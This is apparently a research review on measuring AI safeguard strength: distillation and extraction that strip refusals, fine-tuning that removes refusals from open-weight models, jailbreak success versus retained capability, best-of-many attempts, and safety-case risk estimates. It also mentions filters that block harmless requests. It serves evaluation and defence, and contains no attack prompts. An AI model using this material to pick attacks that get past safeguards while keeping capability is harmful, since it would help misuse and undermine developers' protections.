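| Copy's accuracy | 47.3% | 30.0% | 81.4% | 51.8% |
| Copy's accuracy, top class only | 47.0% | 47.0% | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Honest users who need only the top class lose nothing. Ullah and Khojasteh compare this with a break-even rule, under which a defence that lowers the original's accuracy as much as the copy's is no better than offering a worse model. An earlier version of the method failed that test on CIFAR-100, where one setting lowered the original's accuracy by 12.2 points and the copy's by 5.9.

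The defence makes the probabilities much less useful to users who rely on them. It guarantees only that the top class stays about 5% more probable than its nearest rival, or keeps its original lead if that was smaller. By the paper's formulas, more than four-fifths of the images reach that limit at the strength shown in the table. A prediction that the original model made with 99% confidence can then appear almost undecided. A clinic that has doctors check only the uncertain scans would need them to check nearly every scan.

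The copier can avoid the whole loss by ignoring the probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this and describe the defence as removing the extra value of the probabilities. The fall in fidelity from 0.49 to 0.31 applies only to a copier who keeps using the probabilities when they do more harm than good. An evaluator who lets the attacker choose the better method would find no protection on either set of images.

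Hurting that copier requires giving some users wrong answers. When Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit for a random tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, the accuracy of the copy trained on top classes fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. The original lost 6.4 points, slightly less than the copy. On CIFAR-10, the copy also lost about 8.5 points, while the original lost 7.9.

Other defences build the exchange rate into their training. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, train a replacement for the original to maximise

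agreement for honest users − λ × agreement between the copy and the original

where agreement runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much the defender cares about copying. Suppose one defence has agreements of 0.98 and 0.80, and another has 0.90 and 0.60. With λ = 0.2, the gentler defence wins by 0.82 to 0.78. With λ = 1, the harsher one wins by 0.30 to 0.18. A defender who publishes only the combined figure hides the choice of λ, and with it how much honest users are paying.

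### How much ability language models pass on

Hasan used a program to score how similar each copy's answers were in meaning to its original's, because counting identical answers would miss correct answers that are worded differently. The test used 5,000 prompts on subjects such as coding, reasoning and summarising. After each copy was trained on its original's answers, the Qwen copy scored 0.862 and the Llama copy scored 0.874.

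The same small models had scored 0.788 and 0.814 before they were trained on any of those answers. If a perfect imitation scores 1, distillation closed about 35% of the gap for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Most of the similarity existed before distillation, probably because any two competent models give similar answers to ordinary questions.

Hasan also had another model judge which of two answers came from the original, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. For Qwen, the judge was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after it (guessing would give 50%). The remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, in technical subjects and on prompts with altered wording. The copy may therefore be weakest in the specialist areas where a copier has most to gain, though a judge can also recognise a technical answer by its style.

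A test with right answers is better evidence of what the copy can do than its similarity to the original. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that training an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's answers closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

Companies' reports of large-scale distillation don't include comparable figures. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts and exchanges as evidence that the threat is real. Those counts measure how much the copiers queried Claude, not how capable their models became or how capable they would have been without Claude's answers.

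### Whether the copy refuses

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation usually measure whether the smaller model keeps the larger one's abilities, but not whether it keeps its safety behaviour. A copy that answers everything could be more useful to an attacker than the original, even if it is less capable.

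Some traits pass to a copy more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a copy picked up behaviour associated with a benchmark even when it trained only on number sequences written by the original. The study also used originals trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared, which they did almost every time. Copies trained on the originals' text inherited little of this behaviour, but those trained on the originals' full output probabilities could inherit much more.

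Ordinary refusals resemble these triggered ones, since they appear only in response to certain requests. Someone who copies a model by collecting its answers to harmless questions will hardly ever see one. This suggests that refusals won't transfer to the copy by accident, although a much wider range of requests sets off ordinary refusals than a single trigger.

The copy may also lose refusals it already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used only harmless instructions to distill three larger models into smaller ones that developers had already trained to refuse. The table shows how often each small model complied with harmful requests, on whichever of four tests showed the largest change. The last column gives results for ordinary training without the larger model's probabilities.

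| Small model and test | Before | After distillation | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The models also became more useful, which the study measured by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. But ordinary training weakened refusals about as much as distillation did in Gemma and Qwen, and distillation weakened them clearly more only in Llama. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training of any kind, as it did when harmless fine-tuning removed refusals from open-weight models.

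The format of the training text also mattered. The figures above come from text marked up as a chat. Without the markup, Gemma's compliance rose only to 19.2%, but its usefulness also improved much less. Gemma's large rise in compliance appeared only when both models received the chat format, and using it for the small model alone gave 18.3%. This suggests a different explanation from that of Budathoki and colleagues, who attribute the effect mainly to the format given to the small model.

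A developer can train a copy to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker has no reason to do so. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a form of distillation from a model that researchers had altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The models trained this way learned its safety behaviour without starting to refuse harmless requests.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) measured imitation and safety in one experiment. They spent about $12 copying Meditron-7B, a medical model, by training Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of its harmless answers. On 50 harmful medical requests, an automatic classifier marked 86% of the copy's responses as unsafe, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama-3 before the training.

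The paper describes the copy as highly faithful, but comparing it with the starting model, Llama-3, doesn't support this. Training Llama-3 on Meditron's answers lowered its similarity to Meditron from 0.50 to 0.42 on a measure that compares the meaning of answers word by word. A measure that compares whole answers showed a small improvement, from 0.32 to 0.35.

The loss of refusals also looks smaller when the copy is compared with the model the attacker started from. Llama-3 gave substantive answers to 78% of the harmful requests before the training, and the copy did so for 94%. Meditron's own results are hard to interpret, because it gave substantive answers to only 14% of the requests while the classifier marked 66% of its responses as unsafe. The classifier doesn't check whether medical advice is correct, so the copy's 86% is a bypass rate, and most of the answers an attacker got could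 still have been wrong.

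## How different joint scores rank the same attacks

Evaluators have combined bypass rate and retained capability by multiplying them, measuring distance from an ideal attack, or setting a floor. The choice of method can change which attack in the same set ranks as most dangerous.

Suppose three attacks on a chatbot have the results below. The figures are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model without its safeguard answers every question correctly, so retained capability is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct.

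| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Best for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | A |
| Retained capability | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 | C |
| Jailbreak tax (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 | C |
| Product | 0.665 | 0.655 | 0.594 | A |
| Distance from the ideal (lower is better) | 0.304 | 0.272 | 0.400 | B |
| Bypass rate, floor of 0.80 | excluded | 0.78 | 0.60 | B |
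| Bypass rate, floor of 0.90 | excluded | excluded | 0.60 | C |

All three attacks lie on the trade-off curve, because each step from A to B to C gives the attacker fewer but better answers. The scores differ in how many extra answers offset a given drop in quality.

### What each score assumes about the attacker

The bypass rate is a suitable score when the attacker can use any answer, right or wrong. For example, someone who wants a screenshot to embarrass the developer doesn't need working instructions.

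The jailbreak tax, which doesn't count refusals, is a suitable score for an attacker who has a few important questions, plenty of time to repeat them, and a lot to lose from a mistake, such as someone following a chemical procedure.

The product is the number of right answers per request. Out of 1,000 requests, A yields 665 right answers, B 655 and C 594. This score suits bulk work in which the attacker can easily discard wrong answers, such as searching many programs for security flaws that a quick test can confirm.

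A ranks first only if wrong answers do the attacker little harm. A produces 285 wrong answers per 1,000 requests, B about 125 and C six. B becomes the best choice if each wrong answer cancels out more than about 6% of the value of a right one, and C becomes the best choice if it cancels out more than about half.

A also loses its lead if the attacker resends each refused request once. If a retry works as often as a first try, the share of requests with a right answer rises to 70% for A, 80% for B and 83% for C. Correcting accuracy for guesswork also changes the order. On a test with four options per question, the products become 0.57 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.59 for C.

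Some tasks need several correct steps after a single bypass. If two steps must both be correct, and each is correct as often as a single answer, the attacker succeeds on 47% of requests with A, 55% with B and 59% with C. This counts retained capability twice. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with a similar score, which multiplied forgetting quality by two accuracy ratios, one on the data the model should keep and one on new data, each relative to a model retrained from scratch. If both ratios fall to 90%, the score drops by 19%.

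Distance from the ideal, the score used in the NeurIPS watermark competition, is harder to match to a kind of attacker. It favours balanced attacks such as B because the larger shortfall dominates the score. Its ranking also depends on the scale of each measure. Halving every quality loss would make A the best attack, and tripling every loss would make C the best. By contrast, multiplying retained capability by a constant doesn't change how the product score ranks the attacks.

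Using a floor means treating output below a certain quality as worthless and any improvement above it as adding nothing. That is roughly true of a program that must run or a fake photograph that must pass a casual look. The winning attack depends on the floor. A wins with any floor up to 0.70, B with a floor above 0.70 and up to 0.84, and C with a floor above 0.84 and up to 0.99.

### When one success is enough

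An attacker who needs only one exploitable flaw may be able to make many attempts and keep whichever works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

When an attacker has five attempts per question and can recognise right answers, all three attacks succeed about 99% of the time or more, so the choice between them hardly matters.

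Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison for ignoring how many attempts each attack had. One attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. Even an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of unmodified requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with settings that made its answers highly varied. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in an earlier study that tried the same requests once each.

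The average success rate isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. Two attacks can both average 20% success over 100 requests but have very different results after 49 attempts at each request. An attack that always works on 20 of the requests and never on the rest will still have succeeded on only 20, while one with a 20% chance on every attempt will almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all 100. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Making a model's answers more varied left the average success rate at about 20% across most settings, but raised the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts.

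### A real ranking that reversed

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight unlearning methods, so a high score there is good for the defender. It used the harmonic mean, which for three measures is

3 / (1/x + 1/y + 1/z)

and falls close to zero if any one of them does. The measures were forgetting, usefulness and privacy, meaning how closely the model resembled one that had never seen the data.

When the harmonic mean included privacy, the SimNPO method came first with 0.53 and GradDiff came last with 0.01. Without privacy, GradDiff came first with 0.87 and SimNPO fell to sixth with 0.49. GradDiff had forgotten the most (0.97) and stayed fairly useful (0.79), but its privacy score was only 0.003 because it had forgotten so aggressively that its behaviour revealed that something had been removed.

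The type of average also affects the ranking. An ordinary average of the same three measures would put GradDiff second, at 0.59, behind SimNPO at 0.65. The researchers had also tuned every method for forgetting and usefulness alone, because a developer would not normally have the retrained model needed to measure privacy. The three-part ranking therefore depends partly on privacy, which none of the methods were tuned for.

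### What survives the choice of score

One attack *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose attack D has a bypass rate of 0.75 and a retained capability of 0.80. B dominates D, so any score that never falls when either measure rises will rank B at least as high as D. The two can tie, for example under a floor of 0.90 that excludes both. D can still score higher than an attack that doesn't dominate it, such as C, whose product is slightly lower than D's 0.60.

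An evaluator can therefore drop D from a comparison of single attacks without knowing anything about the attacker. Publishing the remaining points lets readers apply their own floor or exchange rate.

Excluding dominated methods can still leave useless extremes. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists the undominated methods in one of its tests. One removed almost nothing, leaking 99.9% of the target material, but it hardly affected the text the model was supposed to keep, with a perplexity of 1.24. Another reduced leakage to 38% but badly damaged the model, with perplexity on the retained text rising to 79. The paper's own method fell between them, with 47% leakage and a perplexity of 3.3.

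The paper excludes severe damage by capping perplexity at 10, then checks other caps. Its own method had the lowest leakage under every cap from 5 to 50 and lost first place only when there was no cap. This is more convincing than a win at 10 alone, since few readers would have a reason to prefer 10 to 20.

### The area under a curve

Evaluators sometimes want one number for a trade-off curve, for example to compare two safeguards. A common choice is the *hypervolume*. On a graph with two measures, this is the area of the region that the curve dominates, down to a chosen *reference point*. With three measures, it is a volume.

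For a single attack and a reference point of zero on both axes, the area is a rectangle and equals the product. For A, B and C together, it is

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.84 + 0.17 × 0.70 = 0.864

where 0.18 and 0.17 are the extra bypass rates gained by moving from C to B and from B to A. A larger area means that attackers have better options, and therefore that the safeguard is weaker.

A set of points that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume, as Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020). *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes hypervolume as the only common measure with this property. However, a larger area doesn't prove that one curve dominates the other.

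When the curves cross, moving the reference point can change which safeguard looks stronger. Suppose a second safeguard has only one known attack, whose bypass rate and retained capability are both 0.92. Measured from zero, its area is 0.846, so it looks slightly stronger than the safeguard with attacks A, B and C. Measured from 0.5 on both axes, its area is 0.176, compared with 0.144 for the other, so it looks weaker. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example from optimisation in which one set of solutions leads another by 44 to 40, then trails it by 48 to 49 after the reference point moves.

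Researchers in optimisation often put the reference point slightly beyond the worst results. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) puts it a tenth of the range beyond them on each axis. For A, B and C, this gives a reference point of 0.565 for bypass and 0.671 for capability. With that reference point, B alone has more than three times the area of either A or C, because A barely exceeds the capability reference and C barely exceeds the bypass reference. The rule has little to do with what an attacker needs, and the reference point would move whenever a new attack widened the range on either axis.

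A better reference for capability is what the attacker could get without attacking the model. If a freely available model would be right 80% of the time, A adds nothing to the area. This reference works like a floor and can change scores just as much. *RULE* (2025) compared unlearning methods by the area under their curves, and two methods scored zero once it set a floor of 0.6 on retained quality.

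Area also depends on how hard the evaluators searched for attacks. A new attack can enlarge the area but never shrink it, so a safeguard tested against 50 attacks will tend to look weaker than an equally good one tested against five. Comparing areas makes sense only if the evaluators tested both safeguards against the same attacks with the same budget.

Despite these problems, a curve contains more information than a single setting. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) note that comparisons of unlearning methods usually use one saved version of each model, and that the rule for choosing it affects which method looks best. They rank methods by the area under the whole curve on each of their benchmarks. But a chart of ranks doesn't show how far ahead the top method was.

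A volume computed from three measures can hide a serious weakness in one of them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) scores methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery and usefulness. One method scored 93.0% and 87.1% on the first two but lost half its performance on a set of reasoning tasks. Measured from zero, its volume is about 0.40, the same as for a method that scores 74% on all three. Most developers would probably not consider the two equally good.

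### Error bars on both measures

An attack's success rate and jailbreak tax are both estimates, and Nikolić and colleagues plot each with a 95% confidence interval. A joint score needs an interval too, especially when the top attacks have similar scores.

The products for A and B differ by only one percentage point. If an evaluator tests each attack on a separate set of 100 requests, each product is uncertain by about ±9 points. Distinguishing a one-point difference from chance would take roughly 18,000 requests per attack. Testing both attacks on the same requests would usually reduce that number, but a test of ordinary size still couldn't distinguish A from B by their products.

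Another problem is that evaluators measure retained capability only on the answers they obtain, which reduces the sample size. From 100 requests, C gives about 60 answers. If 59 are right, the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 95% to 102%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from about 91% to 99.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

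An attack that never succeeds provides no answers, so its retained capability is unknown. Its true bypass rate may also be above zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 attempts without a success to keep the chance of wrongly ruling out a 1% rate below 5%. Ruling out lower rates takes far more attempts. If 520 attempts all fail, that result is 77% as likely with a true rate of one in 1,000 as with one in 2,000, so it barely distinguishes the two rates.

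A whole curve can have error bars as well. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) repeated an unlearning experiment five times. The runs reached different levels of forgetting, so the paper estimated every run's curve at the same levels and averaged how much the model had retained at each one. It used only the range that all five runs covered, which avoids extrapolating beyond any run's results.

More data won't correct a biased grader. Chouldechova and colleagues show that

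expected measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where *h* is the share of real successes the grader catches and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. It makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems' answers.

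Grading rules can also change both of an attack's scores. Suppose 20 of A's 95 answers are gibberish, and a stricter grader counts them as failed attempts instead of wrong answers. A's bypass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.75, but its retained capability rises from 0.70 to 0.89. A now passes a retained-capability floor of 0.85, which only C passed before. The product of the two scores stays at 0.665, because the number of right answers hasn't changed.

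### Picking the best of many trials

Evaluators who try many versions of an attack usually report the best version's score, which tends to be too high. Suppose 40 versions all have a true bypass rate of 80%, and an evaluator tests each on 200 requests. Chance alone will make the highest measured rate about 86% on average. The bias depends on how much the versions' true rates differ.

The remedy is to choose the version on one set of requests, then remeasure both its bypass rate and its retained capability on another, since it may have cleared a capability floor by luck. The new figures will be fair estimates for that version, but the search may not have picked the best one.

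Choosing the best of many *answers* is different, because a real attacker may be able to do that too. A best-of-392 rate fairly measures what someone can do if they can make 392 attempts and recognise a success, but it overstates what everyone else can do. In the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, a separate program picked the answer for the grader to judge. The researchers found that letting the grader choose the answer instead would have raised the success rate only modestly. However, the two programs had similar training and may have made the same mistakes.

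A held-out set also matters less when the goal is to do well on the tuning requests themselves. *OpenUnlearning* argues that a developer may tune on the facts the model is supposed to forget, because the aim is to remove those facts, not to generalise to others. The same reasoning applies to an attacker with one fixed list of questions. An evaluator who wants to predict how an attack will do on other questions still needs a held-out set.

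### Why averages understate the threat

Averaging instead understates what an attacker could get. The mean product of A, B and C is 0.638, while choosing A gives 0.665.

Testing attacks separately would not show that an attacker may do better by combining them. Suppose the attacker tries C first and uses A only on the requests that C fails to get answered. If A works as well on those requests as on others, the attacker gets answers to 98% of all requests, and 88% of those answers are right. The combination dominates both A and B, and yields right answers to 86% of requests.

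Taking the best figure from each column would instead overstate what an attacker can achieve, because no available attack has both A's bypass rate of 0.95 and C's retained capability of 0.99.

For each piece of data the model should have forgotten, Triantafillou and colleagues keep only the strongest attack instead of averaging over attacks. They reason that a weak attack's failure is little evidence of how well unlearning worked. The strongest attack can also vary by model. Hossain and colleagues found that one type of fine-tuning was the most harmful on 14 of their 21 models, so an evaluator who used only that type would have understated the worst case on the other seven. Hossain and colleagues also report an average to indicate how much searching an attacker might need to do, which is reasonable as long as the worst case is reported beside it.

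### Which scores carry over

Some scores apply to several safeguards, while others lose their meaning outside the setting they came from.

| Score | Jailbreaks and tampering | Unlearning | Watermark removal | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Yes | No, because knowledge returns by degrees | Yes, at a stated false-alarm rate | Rarely, because success depends on the copy |
| Relative loss of capability | Yes | Yes, for general ability | Only for a stated quality measure | No; use the share of the gap closed |
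| Product | Yes, if both figures come from the same requests | No clear meaning | No clear meaning | No bypass rate to multiply |
| Distance from the ideal | Depends on scale | Depends on scale | Depends on scale | No natural second axis |
| Capability floor | Yes | Yes, measured from the original model | Yes, if the measure reflects what viewers or readers notice | Yes, set above the attacker's starting model |
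| Dominance and the full curve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with capability plotted against queries |
| Hypervolume | With a fixed reference point and the same attacks | Same conditions | Same conditions | Same conditions |

Scores for different kinds of attack usually can't be compared, even when they are calculated the same way. The winning watermark attack had a distance of 0.157, which includes a loss of picture quality, while attack B has a distance of 0.272, which includes a loss of correct answers. The smaller distance therefore doesn't show that the watermark is easier to defeat than the chatbot's refusals. Jailbreaks and tampering can be compared if an evaluator tests both on the same model with the same questions. Each product then gives the share of questions answered correctly, and an attacker with access to the weights could use the products to choose between jailbreaking and tampering.

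## What a safety case should report

Joint scores can rank attacks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm those attacks would add. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for a hypothetical company whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

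### From red-teamers' time to added risk

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests covering the stages at which a novice would need help. The developer then pays a red team to attack its safeguards and try to get the requests answered. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer all requests). A jailbreak that produces only useless answers therefore scores 0, even if it reliably gets past the refusals. The curve reflects both bypass and retained capability, and measures both in terms of time.

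Account bans need to be handled separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open and records when each ban would have happened. Another team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time for each recorded ban. If a red-teamer spends 10 days on jailbreaks and would have lost five accounts, and each ban takes two days to get round, the evasion time is 20 days.

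Clymer and colleagues then estimate the added risk, using these quantities:

- *t* is the time an attacker spends on the whole attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how these times vary among attackers.
- *a* is the number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from each success.
- p_none(*t*), p_pre(*t*) and p_post(*t*) are the chances that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with no AI assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one.
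- *Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

The equations are

added risk = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Each integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths. The last equation treats time spent on evasion as pure delay. At 10 requests a day, 100 requests take 10 days on the unguarded model. If evasion adds 20 days, the attacker needs 30 days for the same chance of success.

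In the paper, the second equation has p_pre where it should almost certainly have p_none, and the version above corrects this. The paper defines p_none for this case but doesn't use it in any equation, and it describes R_none as the risk if nobody deploys the assistant.

### A worked case

As an invented example, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and evading the safeguard always takes twice as long as making the requests. A 90-day attempt on the guarded model then has the same chance of success as a 30-day attempt on the unguarded model.

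| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 days | 10 | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

The guarded model adds 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 successes a year, compared with 3.3 for the unguarded one. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the added risk is $100 million a year. The equation as printed would give 0.9 − 4.1 = −3.2 successes, which would mean that releasing the model prevented most attacks.

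The result depends heavily on the shape of the evasion curve. Suppose the attacker instead spends 20 days finding one jailbreak that then works on every request. The first 100 requests still take 30 days in total, but a 90-day attempt now includes 70 days of useful work instead of 30. If the unguarded model gives a 4% chance of success after 70 days and 19% after 280, the guarded model adds 2.3 successes a year. A report that gave only the time for 100 requests would be the same in both cases, although the added risk is 23 times as high in this one.

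Even with the correction, the equations can produce a negative risk, because p_post falls below p_none when evasion takes more time than the assistant's help saves. Some attackers might waste time this way, but a cautious estimate should assume that they give up on the assistant and work without it. The evaluator can do this by using the higher of p_post and p_none.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It supports only part of the safety case, so the developer must argue separately that the AI adds no comparable risk in other ways, that the safeguards will stay in place, and that the developer will react in time if they weaken. In one simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a promise to respond within one month was enough, but it would not be if an attacker could do the damage in a few days.

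### Where retained capability enters

In this safety case, retained capability affects *E*(*r*). A red-teamer who gets a half-useful answer has to keep trying until an answer gets a high enough grade, which lengthens the evasion time. Also deducting a jailbreak tax would count the same loss twice.

An evaluator who has timed only how long it takes to get answers, whatever their quality, does need to add the repeats. If a share *q* of answers is usable and the attacker can recognise them, *r* usable answers take *r*/*q* answers on average. The last equation becomes

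p_post(r/(qQ) + E(r/q)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where *E* now counts answers obtained. If one answer in five is unusable, 100 usable answers take 125. Making the requests takes 12.5 days instead of 10. If evasion time grows with every request, it rises from 20 days to 25, for a total of 37.5 days. If the attacker needs to find only one jailbreak, evasion stays at 20 days and the total is 32.5. The same loss of capability delays the attacker by 7.5 days in one case and 2.5 in the other.

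In the worked case, the longer delay would remove the added risk. A 90-day attempt would include only 24 days of useful work, and a 300-day attempt only 80. If the chances of success after 24 and 80 days with the unguarded model are 0.7% and 4.5%, both are lower than the attacker's chances with no assistant. The added risk would fall by only 0.1 successes a year, to zero, but this could decide whether the model meets a strict threshold.

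These calculations assume that the attacker can tell which answers to redo. The red-teamers in the main version of the safety case can, because they learn the grade of every answer they submit and can try again five minutes later without penalty. A real novice might discover a mistake only after weeks of failed work. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic test in which red-teamers don't know the right answers and are heavily penalized for each wrong submission. This test is harder to run for long because the red-teamers eventually get requests they have already answered.

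Mistakes that the attacker never notices reduce the chance of success rather than adding time. If a project needs ten correct answers and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%, however long the attacker works. The model assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so an evaluator would have to lower the chance of success directly to account for these mistakes.

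### Whether to count on lost capability

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability. Attackers can choose the jailbreak that reduces capability least, and the strongest one in the study caused almost no loss. A loss measured today may also shrink when the developer releases a more capable model.

Developers of open-weight models have even less reason to assume that removing the safeguards will make a model less capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the training settings, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

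Clymer and colleagues also assume no loss of capability in the most important case, a universal jailbreak. They simulate one by having the guarded model behave exactly like the unguarded model.

The argument for counting lost capability is based on measured exceptions. The rewriting attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested removed most of some models' accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test of agents found an average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues say that risk assessments should not discount the help a jailbroken model gives "without evaluations on specific combinations of models, jailbreaks, and tasks", which still allows a discount based on measurements of the attack in question.

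A safety case that ignores every capability loss can also overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Their safety case already assumes red-teamers who are more skilled than novices, choose the easiest requests first and get immediate feedback. If each of three cautious assumptions doubles the estimated risk, the estimate will be eight times too high.

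That caution also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic set its cybersecurity filter for Claude Fable 5 to block more borderline requests than earlier filters did, including many harmless ones that the company would prefer to allow. A developer who overestimates what attackers obtain may block more harmless requests than the risk justifies.

The developer can settle much of the disagreement by calculating the risk twice, once with the measured loss of capability and once with no loss. If both results fall below the threshold, the safety case doesn't depend on the loss, which is then an extra margin of safety. If the risk falls below the threshold only when the loss is included, the developer has to show that the loss holds for the known attack that does the least damage to the model, on the tasks an attacker would need, and that a better attack is unlikely to appear before the developer can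 respond.

That standard is hard to meet at present. The strongest published attack already prevents a safety case from meeting it for question-answering, and the evidence for larger losses in agents is only preliminary. Assuming no loss is the better default for both until someone has seriously tried to reduce the losses in agents.

### What official guidance and outside proposals ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the evaluation into five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. Its outline doesn't specifically include assessing how capable the model remains after a bypass, although a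 developer could add this to the requirements.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report both how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how models perform after a bypass. It also recommends reporting how often safeguards block harmless prompts, and giving separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

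Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards and its refusals with them. If the model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably with safeguards in place, a company might offer it through a monitored interface but should not release the weights. If the model lacks dangerous capabilities, weak refusals may be tolerable for now but are a warning about its successors.

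Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four commercial models. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. Either figure alone would give an incomplete comparison. The compliance rates come from only 39 questions, so 10 to 15% means four to six answers. They also had no unguarded versions of the models, so they estimated the models' knowledge with questions mild enough for the guarded versions to answer.

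Neither test measures how capable the model remains after a successful attack. Bowen and colleagues also recommend testing whether attackers can get round the safeguards, and scoring the model's answers in those tests would measure its remaining capability.

Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a safety case needs only one sufficient argument, either that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards hold. They reply that evaluations should also help developers and governments prepare for later models and for safeguards that fail. This is a reason to publish both results even if the safety case uses only one.

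*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard covers what the tests contain, how developers run them and how the results inform decisions. Developers could use it for the part of a safeguard report that covers what capability the attacker has left.

### What developers publish

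The study by Wallace and colleagues is the most complete example from a developer. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million. Besides removing refusals, they trained gpt-oss further on biology and on hacking challenges, because a capable attacker might do the same. The attacked model can then be more capable than the original. A scale whose maximum of 1 is set by the helpful-only model's answers can't show that increase.

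One of their biology tests shows why an evaluator needs a test that the released model will answer. The released model scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions because it refused them, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. That increase combines the loss of refusals with any gain in ability. Tests that the released model doesn't refuse measure the change in ability more directly.

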